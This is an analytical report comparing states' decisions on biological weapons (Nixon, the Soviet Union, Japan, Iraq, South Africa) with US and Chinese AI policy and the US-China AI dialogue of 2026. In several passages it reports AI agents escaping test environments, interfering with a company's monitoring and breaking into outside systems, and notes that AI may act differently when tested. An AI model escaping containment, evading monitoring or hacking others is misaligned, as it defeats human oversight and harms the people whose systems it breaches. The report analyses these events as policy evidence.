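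The council met on 18 November. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wanted to keep the existing stockpile, which was cheap and might deter an enemy. DuBridge replied that an attack might take two weeks to show its effects and retaliation another two, and added, "We don't know how it spreads". Wheeler soon conceded that the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and said they would like a minimal defensive research programme. Later in the meeting, Laird denied that biological weapons deterred anyone.

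A week later Nixon announced the decision in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969). He said that biological warfare had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", and that it might cause global epidemics and damage the health of future generations. The formal order, *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), gives no reasons. It confined the programme to defensive research, but allowed whatever offensive research was needed to work out what defences the country required.

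"Uncontrollable" had two meanings during the review. Kissinger's staff mostly meant that a commander couldn't count on the weapon to do what he wanted, which made it a poor purchase. The scientists, and Nixon in his speech, also meant that it might do lasting harm far beyond the target, possibly to Americans. Only this second worry resembles the fear of losing control of a superintelligence. The first is closer to an ordinary complaint about an unreliable product, and it seems to have mattered more inside the government.

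### What else Nixon had to gain

The United States already had nuclear weapons, which could do anything a lethal biological weapon could do, faster and more reliably. Kissinger's staff thought biological weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. According to the minutes in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969), Kissinger asked why anyone would need them once nuclear weapons were in use. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled in *Before the Fall* (1975) asking the president whether to keep a few biological weapons as a deterrent. Nixon answered, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." Britain had reached a similar position more quietly in the 1950s, when it dropped its offensive biological programme as it acquired nuclear weapons.

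The Vietnam War gave Nixon a political reason to renounce biological weapons. Critics at home and abroad were attacking the American use of herbicides and tear gas in the war. Tucker suggests in Issues in Science and Technology that the renunciation may have been a way to deflect this criticism while keeping the chemical arsenal, which the Pentagon valued more. The minutes of the November meeting partly support him. Laird complained that the options paper lacked a plan for handling Congress and the public, and Nixon called the public relations aspect very important and asked for a positive statement.

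Nixon does not seem to have regarded his decision to end the US biological weapons programme as an escape from catastrophe. Wampler (2001), in *The Nixon Administration's Decision to End U.S. Biological Warfare Programs*, a collection of declassified documents, notes that neither Nixon nor Kissinger mentioned the decision in his memoirs. The day after the announcement, Nixon had Kissinger tell the White House staff that President Johnson could not have achieved as much. In 1970, as he widened the war into Cambodia, Nixon complained to Kissinger that people had praised him for the wrong things, including "germs".

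The United States also had a strategic reason to renounce biological weapons, because they were cheap compared with nuclear ones and a poor country that acquired them might be able to deter it. Since the United States could afford nuclear weapons, it had good reason to discourage biological ones. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had been Kissinger's colleague, sent him papers arguing that biological weapons were risky and of limited use. Meselson told PBS's *Plague War* that no country had developed a biological weapon without a massive effort, though the effort was still very small compared with a nuclear programme. Tucker thinks the renunciation was partly an attempt to persuade other governments that biological weapons had little military value, a message he considers misleading.

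If he is right, the talk of uncontrollable consequences was meant both to explain American restraint and to discourage others from acquiring biological weapons. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo still tried to make them in the 1990s, and al-Qaeda took an interest in them later in the decade.

It is hard to say how much Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons owed to fear of uncontrollable effects and how much to doubts about their military usefulness. After the same review, he kept lethal chemical weapons, although many of the same critics opposed them. Chemical agents don't reproduce, so their effects are easier to confine. They also had a clearer military purpose, because the Soviet Union had a large stockpile and American generals wanted to be able to retaliate in kind. Nixon therefore had reason to treat the two kinds of weapon differently whether he cared mainly about control or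 mainly about usefulness.

Toxins are a more revealing case because they are poisons that come from living things but are not alive, so they cannot multiply, mutate or start an epidemic. If fear of uncontrolled spread had been the only reason for Nixon's decision, he could have kept them. The November announcement left their status unclear, and in February 1970 he renounced them too. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview with Meselson, credits Meselson with persuading him. The Joint Chiefs thought only one of the toxins in the stockpile was worth further research, and keeping any of them would have made the November announcement look half-hearted. Low military value and political consistency explain this decision better than fear of losing control.

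### Was the stated reason true?

Tucker calls Nixon's explanation "demonstrably false" for two reasons. Extensive field trials had shown that the agents behaved fairly predictably under a wide range of conditions. None of the agents in the American stockpile spread from person to person, so they could not have caused a global epidemic.

He is surely right about epidemics in the case of the American stockpile. But Nixon was talking about biological warfare in general, and another country might have used contagious agents, as the Soviet Union later prepared to do. The field trials also could not settle the scientists' worries. A one-night trial at sea can show where a cloud goes and whether it infects caged animals, but it reveals little about what happens over the following years if an agent settles in the soil or in wild animals, or changes as it spreads. Britain had learned something about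 these long-term effects on Gruinard, a small Scottish island where it tested anthrax bombs during the Second World War and which remained closed to the public until 1990.

So the generals could have been right about the hours after an attack, and the scientists about the years after it. AI developers face a similar problem when a system behaves well in every test. The tests are evidence about the conditions they cover, but the most serious worries are about untested conditions.

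The generals could call the weapons controllable partly because the American programme, faced with the danger of losing control of them, had worked for years to reduce it. The programme had chosen agents that do not pass from person to person and paid for large trials to learn how they behaved.

### Why the Soviet Union went on

Nixon's decision helped produce the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. It was the first treaty to ban a whole category of weapons of mass destruction. Members may not develop, make or stockpile biological weapons, though they may study diseases for peaceful and protective purposes. The convention has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Kissinger had warned Nixon in 1969 that the British draft treaty provided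 no on-site verification. The United States could accept this weakness more easily because it had already decided it did not want the weapons.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and became one of the three governments responsible for its official records, but secretly expanded its own weapons programme. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian producer of medicines. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), by the historians Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, describes a programme that employed tens of thousands of people. The Soviet programme was far larger than the American one and included contagious diseases such as smallpox.

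Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, explained in *Biohazard* (1999) that the Soviet military intended its contagious agents for distant targets such as American cities. Distance was a poor substitute for control, since smallpox had been crossing oceans for centuries. But planners who knew that a weapon could spread beyond its target accepted the danger by imagining that it would spread far from home.

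One of several explanations that defectors and historians give for the Soviet decision is that Soviet officials did not believe the United States had stopped. Alibek recalled that he and his colleagues dismissed Nixon's announcement and assumed that the Americans were hiding their work more carefully. They had some grounds for suspicion. According to Wampler, American defensive research still left room for studying offensive uses, and a retired head of the American programme had claimed in 1964 that biological weapons could stop a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. A Senate investigation in 1975 found that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had kept a small stock of biological agents and toxins in violation of Nixon's order.

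The United States may also have encouraged the suspicion deliberately. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and Cold War historian, reported in *Polyakov's Run* (2000) that American intelligence had used double agents to feed Moscow false information about a continuing secret programme, apparently to make Soviet scientists waste money. If Moscow believed the information, it helped to provoke an expansion of the Soviet programme, and the danger of that expansion far outweighed the benefit of the waste.

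Scientists' ambition mattered too. Soviet biology had fallen badly behind because Stalin had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics. In the early 1970s Yuri Ovchinnikov, a leading biochemist, helped to persuade the leadership that modern molecular biology could produce new weapons. As a result, the neglected field received laboratories and funding. People whose careers were at stake also stood to gain from believing that the Americans were still working on biological weapons, so the suspicion may have been partly a convenient excuse.

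At least some of the Soviet doubt that the United States had ended its biological weapons programme was sincere. Nixon's announcement, the treaty and twenty years of American statements had not persuaded Alibek. In December 1991 he joined a Soviet team that visited former American weapons sites, and he wrote that what he saw there convinced him that the programme really had ended.

Fear of an uncontrollable epidemic plays little part in any of these explanations, and even a fatal accident did not create enough of it to stop the work. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat and continued production, moving much of it to a remote site in Kazakhstan. Some people hope that a warning of this kind would slow a race to superintelligence. This one happened to the state that was racing,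 but secrecy kept most of the public from learning what it meant, and the officials who knew treated it as a problem of safety and location.

President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had existed and ordered it to end. This followed the 1989 defection of Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, as well as pressure from the American and British governments and the collapse of the Soviet Union. The US State Department still judged in its 2024 report on arms control compliance that Russia had an offensive programme. Governments have also failed to add monitoring to the treaty. In July 2001 the administration of George W. Bush rejected a protocol that would have done so, because it doubted that monitoring would catch violators and feared that it would expose secret defensive research and companies' confidential business information.

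Regis, whose book Tucker was reviewing, considered Nixon's decision naive because the Soviet Union went on to cheat. Tucker finds this too harsh. He thinks many more states would probably have pursued biological weapons if the United States had not discredited them by giving up its own. No one can test this, but it is plausible, and it suggests that one power's restraint may discourage other states even when its main rival does not follow. Nixon's decision also depended on the United States not needing the weapons. It would have been much harder for a government that believed Soviet biological weapons would decide the next war.

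### Japan, Iraq and South Africa

Japan is the clearest case of a state whose biological weapons harmed its own side. In the 1930s Shiro Ishii, an army doctor, persuaded his superiors to set up what became known as Unit 731, a secret establishment in occupied Manchuria. According to Tucker, Ishii aimed to turn disease into an effective weapon by making its effects more predictable and controllable. His unit killed prisoners in experiments, and in 1940 Japanese aircraft caused outbreaks of plague in Chinese towns.

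In 1942 the Japanese army spread disease during a campaign in Zhejiang province, and its own troops then entered the contaminated areas. Sheldon Harris, in *Factories of Death* (1994), cites a captured Japanese soldier who told American interrogators of more than 10,000 casualties among the troops and at least 1,700 deaths. These figures are uncertain because they rest largely on this one prisoner's account. Ishii lost his command that year, though historians disagree about the reason. The programme continued without him, and he returned to lead it in 1945.

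One episode from the end of the war fits the theory of self-deterrence better. Japanese officers planned to attack the coast of California with disease, using aircraft launched from submarines. According to accounts published long afterwards, the chief of the army's general staff, Yoshijiro Umezu, vetoed the plan in March 1945. He reportedly warned that it would turn a war between two countries into an endless war between humanity and bacteria, and that the world would despise Japan. If this is accurate, a senior commander refused to use an uncontrollable weapon while his country was losing, when the temptation to gamble should have been strongest. But the evidence is thin, and Japan had few submarines to spare by then. Umezu also did not end the wider programme when he vetoed this operation.

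Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so it had a reason to want biological weapons that Nixon did not. Before the 1991 Gulf War it filled bombs and missile warheads with agents that do not spread from person to person, but it never used them. The most likely reason is fear of retaliation. Iraq's foreign minister at the time, Tariq Aziz, later told the head of the United Nations inspectors that Baghdad had taken an American warning of severe consequences to mean nuclear retaliation. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in the early 1990s and gave up hope of rebuilding quickly after inspectors demolished its main production site in 1996. Inspections and the wish to escape sanctions appear to have mattered far more in ending the programme than any fear of the weapons themselves.

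South Africa's apartheid government went further in seeking weapons it could control. Its secret programme, Project Coast, ran from the early 1980s to the early 1990s under a military doctor, Wouter Basson. Chandré Gould and Peter Folb found in *Project Coast* (2002) that much of the biological work went into supplying poisons for killing individual opponents, and that the programme did not produce a large battlefield arsenal. A poison meant for one person carries little risk of an epidemic. The government closed the programme as apartheid was ending and the conflicts that had justified it were winding down. American and British officials pressed the government to account for what remained.

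### What carries over to AI

Of these five states, only the United States gave up biological weapons while free to continue and cited fear of losing control. It had also judged that the weapons added little. As in the LessWrong model described earlier, even a small danger can justify restraint when the prize is worth very little. Nixon had so little to gain from the weapons that he did not need to know how likely a lasting disaster was.

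Low military value is not enough to end a programme, however. The Soviet Union also had thousands of nuclear weapons, so by the American reasoning it did not need smallpox weapons either. It continued its programme because it distrusted the United States, influential people gained from the work, and nobody could check whether it had stopped. A state can still pursue an uncontrollable technology that it finds useless if its officials believe a rival knows something they don't.

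States that wanted biological weapons generally looked for a version they could control. American and Iraqi planners chose agents that do not spread between people, South Africans used poisons on individuals, and Soviet planners relied on distance from the target. If AI follows this pattern, a government that fears a runaway superintelligence will be more likely to build something narrower, or the same thing with more monitoring, than to stop. That would be an improvement if the controls worked, but it would also give the government a reason to continue and to overestimate its controls.

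The comparison with AI is weak in several respects, and most of them make restraint harder for AI.

- Biological weapons had no commercial value. By Wheeler's figures, the United States was spending about $7 million a year on agents and delivery systems, and no customers or investors objected when it stopped. AI systems are products. A government that halted their development would give up economic growth and tax revenue as well as a weapon, and would face companies with a great deal to lose.
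- Nobody expected germs to bring lasting dominance. Kissinger's staff knew of no country that considered them vital, or even important, to its security. Advocates of racing to superintelligence believe that the winner may gain a decisive advantage over every other state.
- Nixon had a substitute. Nuclear weapons already deterred the attacks that biological weapons were supposed to deter. A state that believes a rival is close to superintelligence may see nothing else that would protect it.
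- The decision was easy to reverse at first. Kissinger's notes point out that the United States could quickly resume production if it kept its researchers and its plant in readiness. A state that abandons a race to superintelligence may doubt that it will get another chance.
- People have regarded poison and disease as dishonourable weapons for centuries. Tucker believes that this taboo has done much to keep states from using them. There is no comparable revulsion against building intelligent machines, which most people encounter as useful tools.
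- Germs do not conceal anything. A microbe can mutate, but it does not behave differently because it is in a trial. OpenAI's agents, by contrast, have already interfered with the company's monitoring. Tests of AI may therefore be less informative than the Army's field trials were.

Two differences, however, suggest that restraint may be easier with AI. A biological programme can hide inside an ordinary pharmaceutical plant, as the Soviet one did, whereas training the most capable AI currently takes enormous data centres that other governments can at least locate. The worst outcome that people fear from AI is also much worse. Nixon spoke of epidemics and the health of future generations, but none of the officials at the November meeting seems to have thought that the American stockpile might end human history. A leader who believed that about superintelligence would have a far stronger reason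 to stop than Nixon did, but would also be giving up far more if superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage, as some believe.

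## What do Washington and Beijing believe, and how have they acted?

The American and Chinese governments both say that people must stay in control of AI, but neither has slowed its development for fear of losing that control. American officials talk mostly about winning the race and about hacking. Chinese officials mention loss of control more often, but they also want AI throughout their economy as soon as possible. It is hard to know what either leadership privately believes, because nothing public about AI is comparable to the declassified papers that eventually revealed what Nixon's officials told each other about biological weapons. The best check on an official statement is therefore what the government did next.

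### What American officials fear

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. The plan promised to remove regulations that hold companies back, speed up permits for data centres and sell American AI to allies. Its main argument was that the country with the largest AI industry would set the world's standards and gain economic and military benefits.

The plan says that developers often can't explain why a model produced a particular output, and it recommends research on control and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. But it describes unpredictability as a problem because it makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. Kissinger's staff had much the same complaint about biological weapons, but the plan's remedy is to make AI reliable enough to use. The plan also calls for government experts to test advanced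 models for their value in cyberattacks and in making weapons of mass destruction, which are dangers of misuse.

By September 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and several people inside the leading companies had issued public warnings, but President Trump still emphasized winning. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that he told reporters in Ireland that "Whoever wins with AI wins" and played down the need to slow development. Rendall and colleagues cite a *New York Times* headline of 14 September in which Trump says that a smart president is all it takes to rein in AI. *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) reports that he has also repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. Trump seems to doubt the danger or to think it easily managed, and either belief would leave little to deter him.

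His administration has interfered with American companies more than this suggests. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports these facts and calls the result a licensing system in practice.

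So the government did delay American AI, if only for weeks. The main motive was probably fear of hacking. Two months before the order, Anthropic had restricted another model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability, and export controls are meant to keep technology out of foreign hands. A government afraid that Anthropic would lose control of its own system would have had to examine training and internal testing as well as release, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal tests. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the government checks for loss of control.

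The American official who comes closest to discussing the difficulty of controlling AI is the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who has led the AI talks with China. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology" in a speech on 10 November. Ten days later he told CNBC that American laboratories had to keep their lead, as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent was talking about hacking, not extinction, but he placed the danger in the rival's AI and concluded that the United States should stay ahead, which is the reasoning behind Tan's saviour premium.

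### What Chinese officials fear

Chinese official texts describe loss of control more directly. In September 2024 a national standards committee issued an AI Safety Governance Framework, which warned that future AI might acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. A second version, in September 2025, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. In April 2025 President Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, that AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities. He called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response systems to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable.

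Xi made a similar statement in front of Trump at the White House in September 2026, saying that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to keep AI development "always under human control", according to ABC News. He repeated the point when they met again in November.

However, "controllable" has several meanings in Chinese politics. Officials often pair it with a word meaning "self-reliant" to describe technology that foreign governments can't cut off. It can also refer to the party's control over what people read. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require companies to assess and register many public services before launch, but the assessments deal largely with political and social content. The 2024 framework plainly refers to loss of control in this report's sense, but a leader's general call for controllable AI may not.

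These warnings haven't led Beijing to hold AI back either. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a plan called "AI Plus", which aims to have AI agents and smart devices in use across more than 70% of the areas it covers by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. Earlier that year the government had created an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan ($8 billion). At Davos in January 2025, Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang explained how warning about AI fits with promoting it, saying that a driver who is unsure of the brakes can't press the accelerator with confidence.

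Ding treats control as what makes speed possible. The comparison therefore implies restraint only while officials think the brakes are faulty. It could also encourage the risk compensation that Stafford and colleagues describe.

Chinese leaders also gain from sounding careful. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July, where Xi called for shared rules and technical standards. A reputation for responsibility helps China with such partners, particularly while the American president rejects global regulation. The Chinese warnings may still be sincere. The passages on self-copying and power-seeking are in a technical document that few foreign ministers will read, which is some reason to think that at least the experts who drafted it meant them.

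### Is China racing to superintelligence?

American advocates of racing usually assume that China is racing too. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI first. Rendall and colleagues quote the recommendation as an example of how the idea of a race has taken hold in the United States. They think that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that American policy could provoke it to start.

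*The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese sprint toward superintelligence, and that the American story of a race could make itself true. China's national policy, AI Plus, gives this view considerable support because it focuses on using AI in factories, hospitals and government offices. Spending also supports it. In February 2025 the Chinese company Alibaba promised 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, for AI and cloud computing over three years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together invested more than $300 billion in 2025 alone, most of it in data centres.

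Other evidence suggests that China is serious about artificial general intelligence (AGI). In April 2023 the Politburo called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, and the city of Beijing issued measures to promote it the following month. The phrase is usually translated as "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which could describe an ordinary chatbot. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argue that Chinese institutes are serious about AGI and are pursuing it by several routes, including brain-inspired methods, which Americans overlook because they watch only large language models. DeepSeek, China's best-known AI start-up, says its goal is AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and only a starting point, and that the ultimate aim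 was superintelligence.

The two sides are partly arguing about different actors. Some Chinese companies want to build superintelligence, but no public document shows that the Chinese state has made it a national goal with a budget and a deadline. As far as outsiders can tell, Ó hÉigeartaigh is probably right about the state, as are Rendall and colleagues. A secret state programme is possible, but its data centres would be hard to hide.

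The United States and China are also racing to develop AI that falls short of superintelligence. Chinese officials want to catch up with American AI and stop depending on American technology. Asia Times describes a consensus among Chinese commentators that further American restrictions will only push Chinese firms toward self-sufficiency. If the commentators are right, rivalry is already making China develop AI faster than it otherwise would, whatever its leaders think about superintelligence.

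The reason for any Chinese restraint matters more to the question of deterrence than its extent. China may hold back from superintelligence because its leaders fear losing control, doubt that it is possible or see more profit in applications, or because the country lacks chips. Bessent said in November that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips, according to AsiaOne. A state that lacks the means to race has not been deterred, and it might start once it has them. The evidence is strongest for the lack of chips and the preference for applications.

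### The agreement of September 2026

Chinese and American officials had already met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI (CGTN, *China, U.S. hold first meeting of inter-governmental dialogue on AI*, 2024). The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American delegation, and the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese one. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* concludes that Washington saw the talks as a matter of national security and technology, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the relationship. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, link the meeting's failure to the make-up of the delegations and want future ones to pair senior officials with technical experts. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and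 Xi did agree that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

The idea of regular talks returned when Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. The two leaders agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to a Chinese spokesman cited in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Times reported that when the American side began preparing for it in the summer, Chinese state media and commentators said Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. This is discouraging because it suggests that when a state proposes talks out of worry about the technology, its rival may think it is worried about losing.

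Trade negotiators did much of the preparation for Xi's state visit. Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September and described the talks as successful, with a focus on trade and AI, according to The Korea Times' *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). By the time Xi arrived on 23 September, fears of catastrophe had put AI at the top of the agenda, according to Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). That same day, the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the United Nations Security Council on AI's dangers.

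Late on 25 September the White House published a fact sheet with two results on AI. The United States and China had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, and they would set up a channel for "SI incidents". Beijing published its own list the next day. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the same two results in nearly the same words, but it calls the talks a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and refers to "AI incidents". The American version sets the next exchange for "by November 2026", and the Chinese version for "in November 2026".

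Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence", so the dialogue's American title refers to AI in general, not specifically to machines far more capable than people. According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text doesn't use it. If the governments can't agree on a name for the technology, they may also struggle to agree on what counts as a serious incident, which Berkowitz reports was unclear from the start.

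The agreement contains no limit on training, no inspections and no promise to slow down. It comes seventh of eight on the Chinese list. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* reports that Trump said at the time he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Beijing was warmer about the dialogue, judging by the Express Tribune headline *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026).

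The incident channel could still be useful. In RAND's exercise on rogue AI, a quick message from Beijing might have settled whom to blame. But the channel works only if a government knows something has gone wrong and is willing to tell its main rival. OpenAI was slow to notice the July break-in, and the Soviet Union lied about Sverdlovsk, so neither condition is safe to assume. The channel also doesn't discourage either side from building systems that might cause an incident.

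### What happened in November

Bessent's speech of 10 November was the most detailed preview of the next exchange. He expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, and he wanted each to be able to warn the other promptly of a serious incident. He also warned that American and Chinese interests would not always coincide. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that his account of the dialogue contained no commitment to slow AI development. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in public statements about who would staff the warning channel or what would follow an alert.

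Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The official Chinese account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), says that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI and that Trump proposed more cooperation in "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The same day, Trump told the other leaders that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, though he acknowledged that AI had harmful elements that needed careful management. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the meeting describes no specific safety mechanism.

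Bessent reported the one new result on his return, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This goes further than the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it does not appear in Xiong's account. According to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither government had explained by 28 November how the agreement would work.

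Even if both countries keep this promise, it has little to do with the fear of losing control of AI that is supposed to deter a race. It restricts what commanders may delegate to AI, not how capable the AI may become. It also wouldn't cover an agent that escaped from a laboratory, because nobody would have delegated a military decision to it. Both leaders could accept the promise without giving up any of the advantages they hope to gain from AI. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with competition.

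Neither Xiong's account nor Bessent's interview mentions a working session on testing methods or the opening of the incident channel. The exchange promised for November thus seems to have been mainly a conversation between the leaders, although officials may have met without announcing it. The same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted as one of the tests of the improved relationship. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

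The dialogue between Washington and Beijing still has value, though a modest version may be the only one available. MacCarthy and Schonander had recommended in July that it be limited to exchanging technical practice and avoid anything like arms control. Before the September summit, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) wrote in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down but that they had plenty to discuss. In a stag hunt, regular contact can make each side more confident that the other would keep a pause, but neither government has proposed one so far.

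### Did the agent incidents change policy?

The break-ins of 2026 offer some evidence that visible failures frighten governments into restraint, but mostly in places that are not leading the race.

Australia's prime minister called the breach of the country's Medicare portal "completely unacceptable", and in November Information Age reported that the government was planning a crackdown on AI.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web explained that month. By mid-October the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also got out of test environments and hacked other systems, how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg,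 reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

Such a fine comes close to what Tan recommends, because it falls on the developer alone. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum would be €600 million, which would hurt but would hardly outweigh the gains these companies expect. Some lawyers also argue that the Act's research exemption puts internal tests outside the Commission's authority. If they are right, the law doesn't cover the circumstances in which OpenAI's agents broke out.

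The incidents prompted Europe to use its existing rules and Australia to consider new ones. Neither had a leading AI company of its own to hold back, so they gave up little by being strict. The United States would give up much more, and its clearest response was the incident channel. The incidents may not have prompted even that, since Washington and Beijing had agreed in May, before the break-ins, to start talking. Trump made his remarks in Ireland after the break-ins.

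### Is official concern rising?

Roussel and colleagues, whose model appears earlier in this report, argue that states increasingly see advanced AI as dangerous, and that this makes a moratorium more likely. Their policy evidence ends in 2024, and the trend looked steady up to then. In November 2023 the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, including harm from problems of control. American policy has since moved both toward and away from treating advanced AI as dangerous.

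| Date | What the American government did | Apparent concern about AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden required developers of the most powerful models to report safety tests | Rising |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi agreed on human control of nuclear decisions | Rising |
| January 2025 | Trump revoked Biden's order | Falling |
| February 2025 | The United States refused to sign the statement of the Paris AI summit, which China signed | Falling |
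| July 2025 | The AI Action Plan promised to win the race | Falling |
| June 2026 | Trump ordered a voluntary framework for access to models before release | Rising, probably about hacking |
| September 2026 | Trump agreed to an incident channel but resisted new guardrails | Mixed |
| November 2026 | Trump agreed to limits on military AI but opposed global regulation | Mixed |

Most of the decline in 2025 followed a change of president, not new evidence that AI was safe. A government's perception of risk can evidently fall as quickly as it rose, which is a problem for any moratorium that depends on it. The recovery in 2026 is more impressive because it happened under an administration that had campaigned against this kind of caution, and it supports the claim that perceived risk is rising again. But hacking explains most of the recovery, so it doesn't show that the perceived risk of losing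 control is rising.

Even in Roussel and colleagues' own model, more concern would not necessarily bring a moratorium closer, because the result depends on how bad a catastrophe would be relative to the value of winning. If leaders come to believe that AI is both twice as dangerous and twice as valuable as they had thought, that ratio does not change. Trump's slogan about winning suggests that his estimate of the value of winning, at least, is very high.

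The model can also be compared with the behaviour of American officials, who believe they are ahead. In the earlier example, a state with a clear lead should slow down, even against a racing rival, once it thinks catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as victory is good. Taken literally, the officials' refusal to slow down would mean that they consider the destruction of their country hardly worse than coming second. Much more likely, they reject one of the model's assumptions, probably that moving faster is more dangerous. An official who thinks American companies can move fast without losing control of AI sees no reason to give up speed for safety.

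China's record is steadier than that of the United States. Its official warnings have become more explicit since 2023, and no change of government has interrupted them. But China has not offered to stop or limit development of its most capable systems either, and because it has never had the lead, its leaders have not had to choose between caution and keeping it.

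## Why do companies that warn of losing control keep building?

Several heads of the leading AI companies have said publicly that AI could destroy humanity. A government that races to build advanced AI may not believe it could escape control, but these leaders can't give that excuse, so their conduct is the clearest test of whether fear of losing control deters anyone. That fear has not stopped them from building in more than a decade, though it did make OpenAI halt some of its training for a few weeks in the summer of 2026.

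### What the leaders have said

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The statement leaves out how likely extinction is and how it might happen, so people with quite different fears could agree to it.

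Some leaders have been more specific. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, answered written questions on LessWrong, and Altman wrote on his blog. Amodei spoke on the podcast *The Logan Bartlett Show*, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, spoke at the Abundance Summit. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, posted his estimate on X, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*.

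| Date | Who | Words | Outcome in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | Legg | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction soon after human-level AI |
| February 2015 | Altman | "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" | Superhuman machine intelligence (no figure) |
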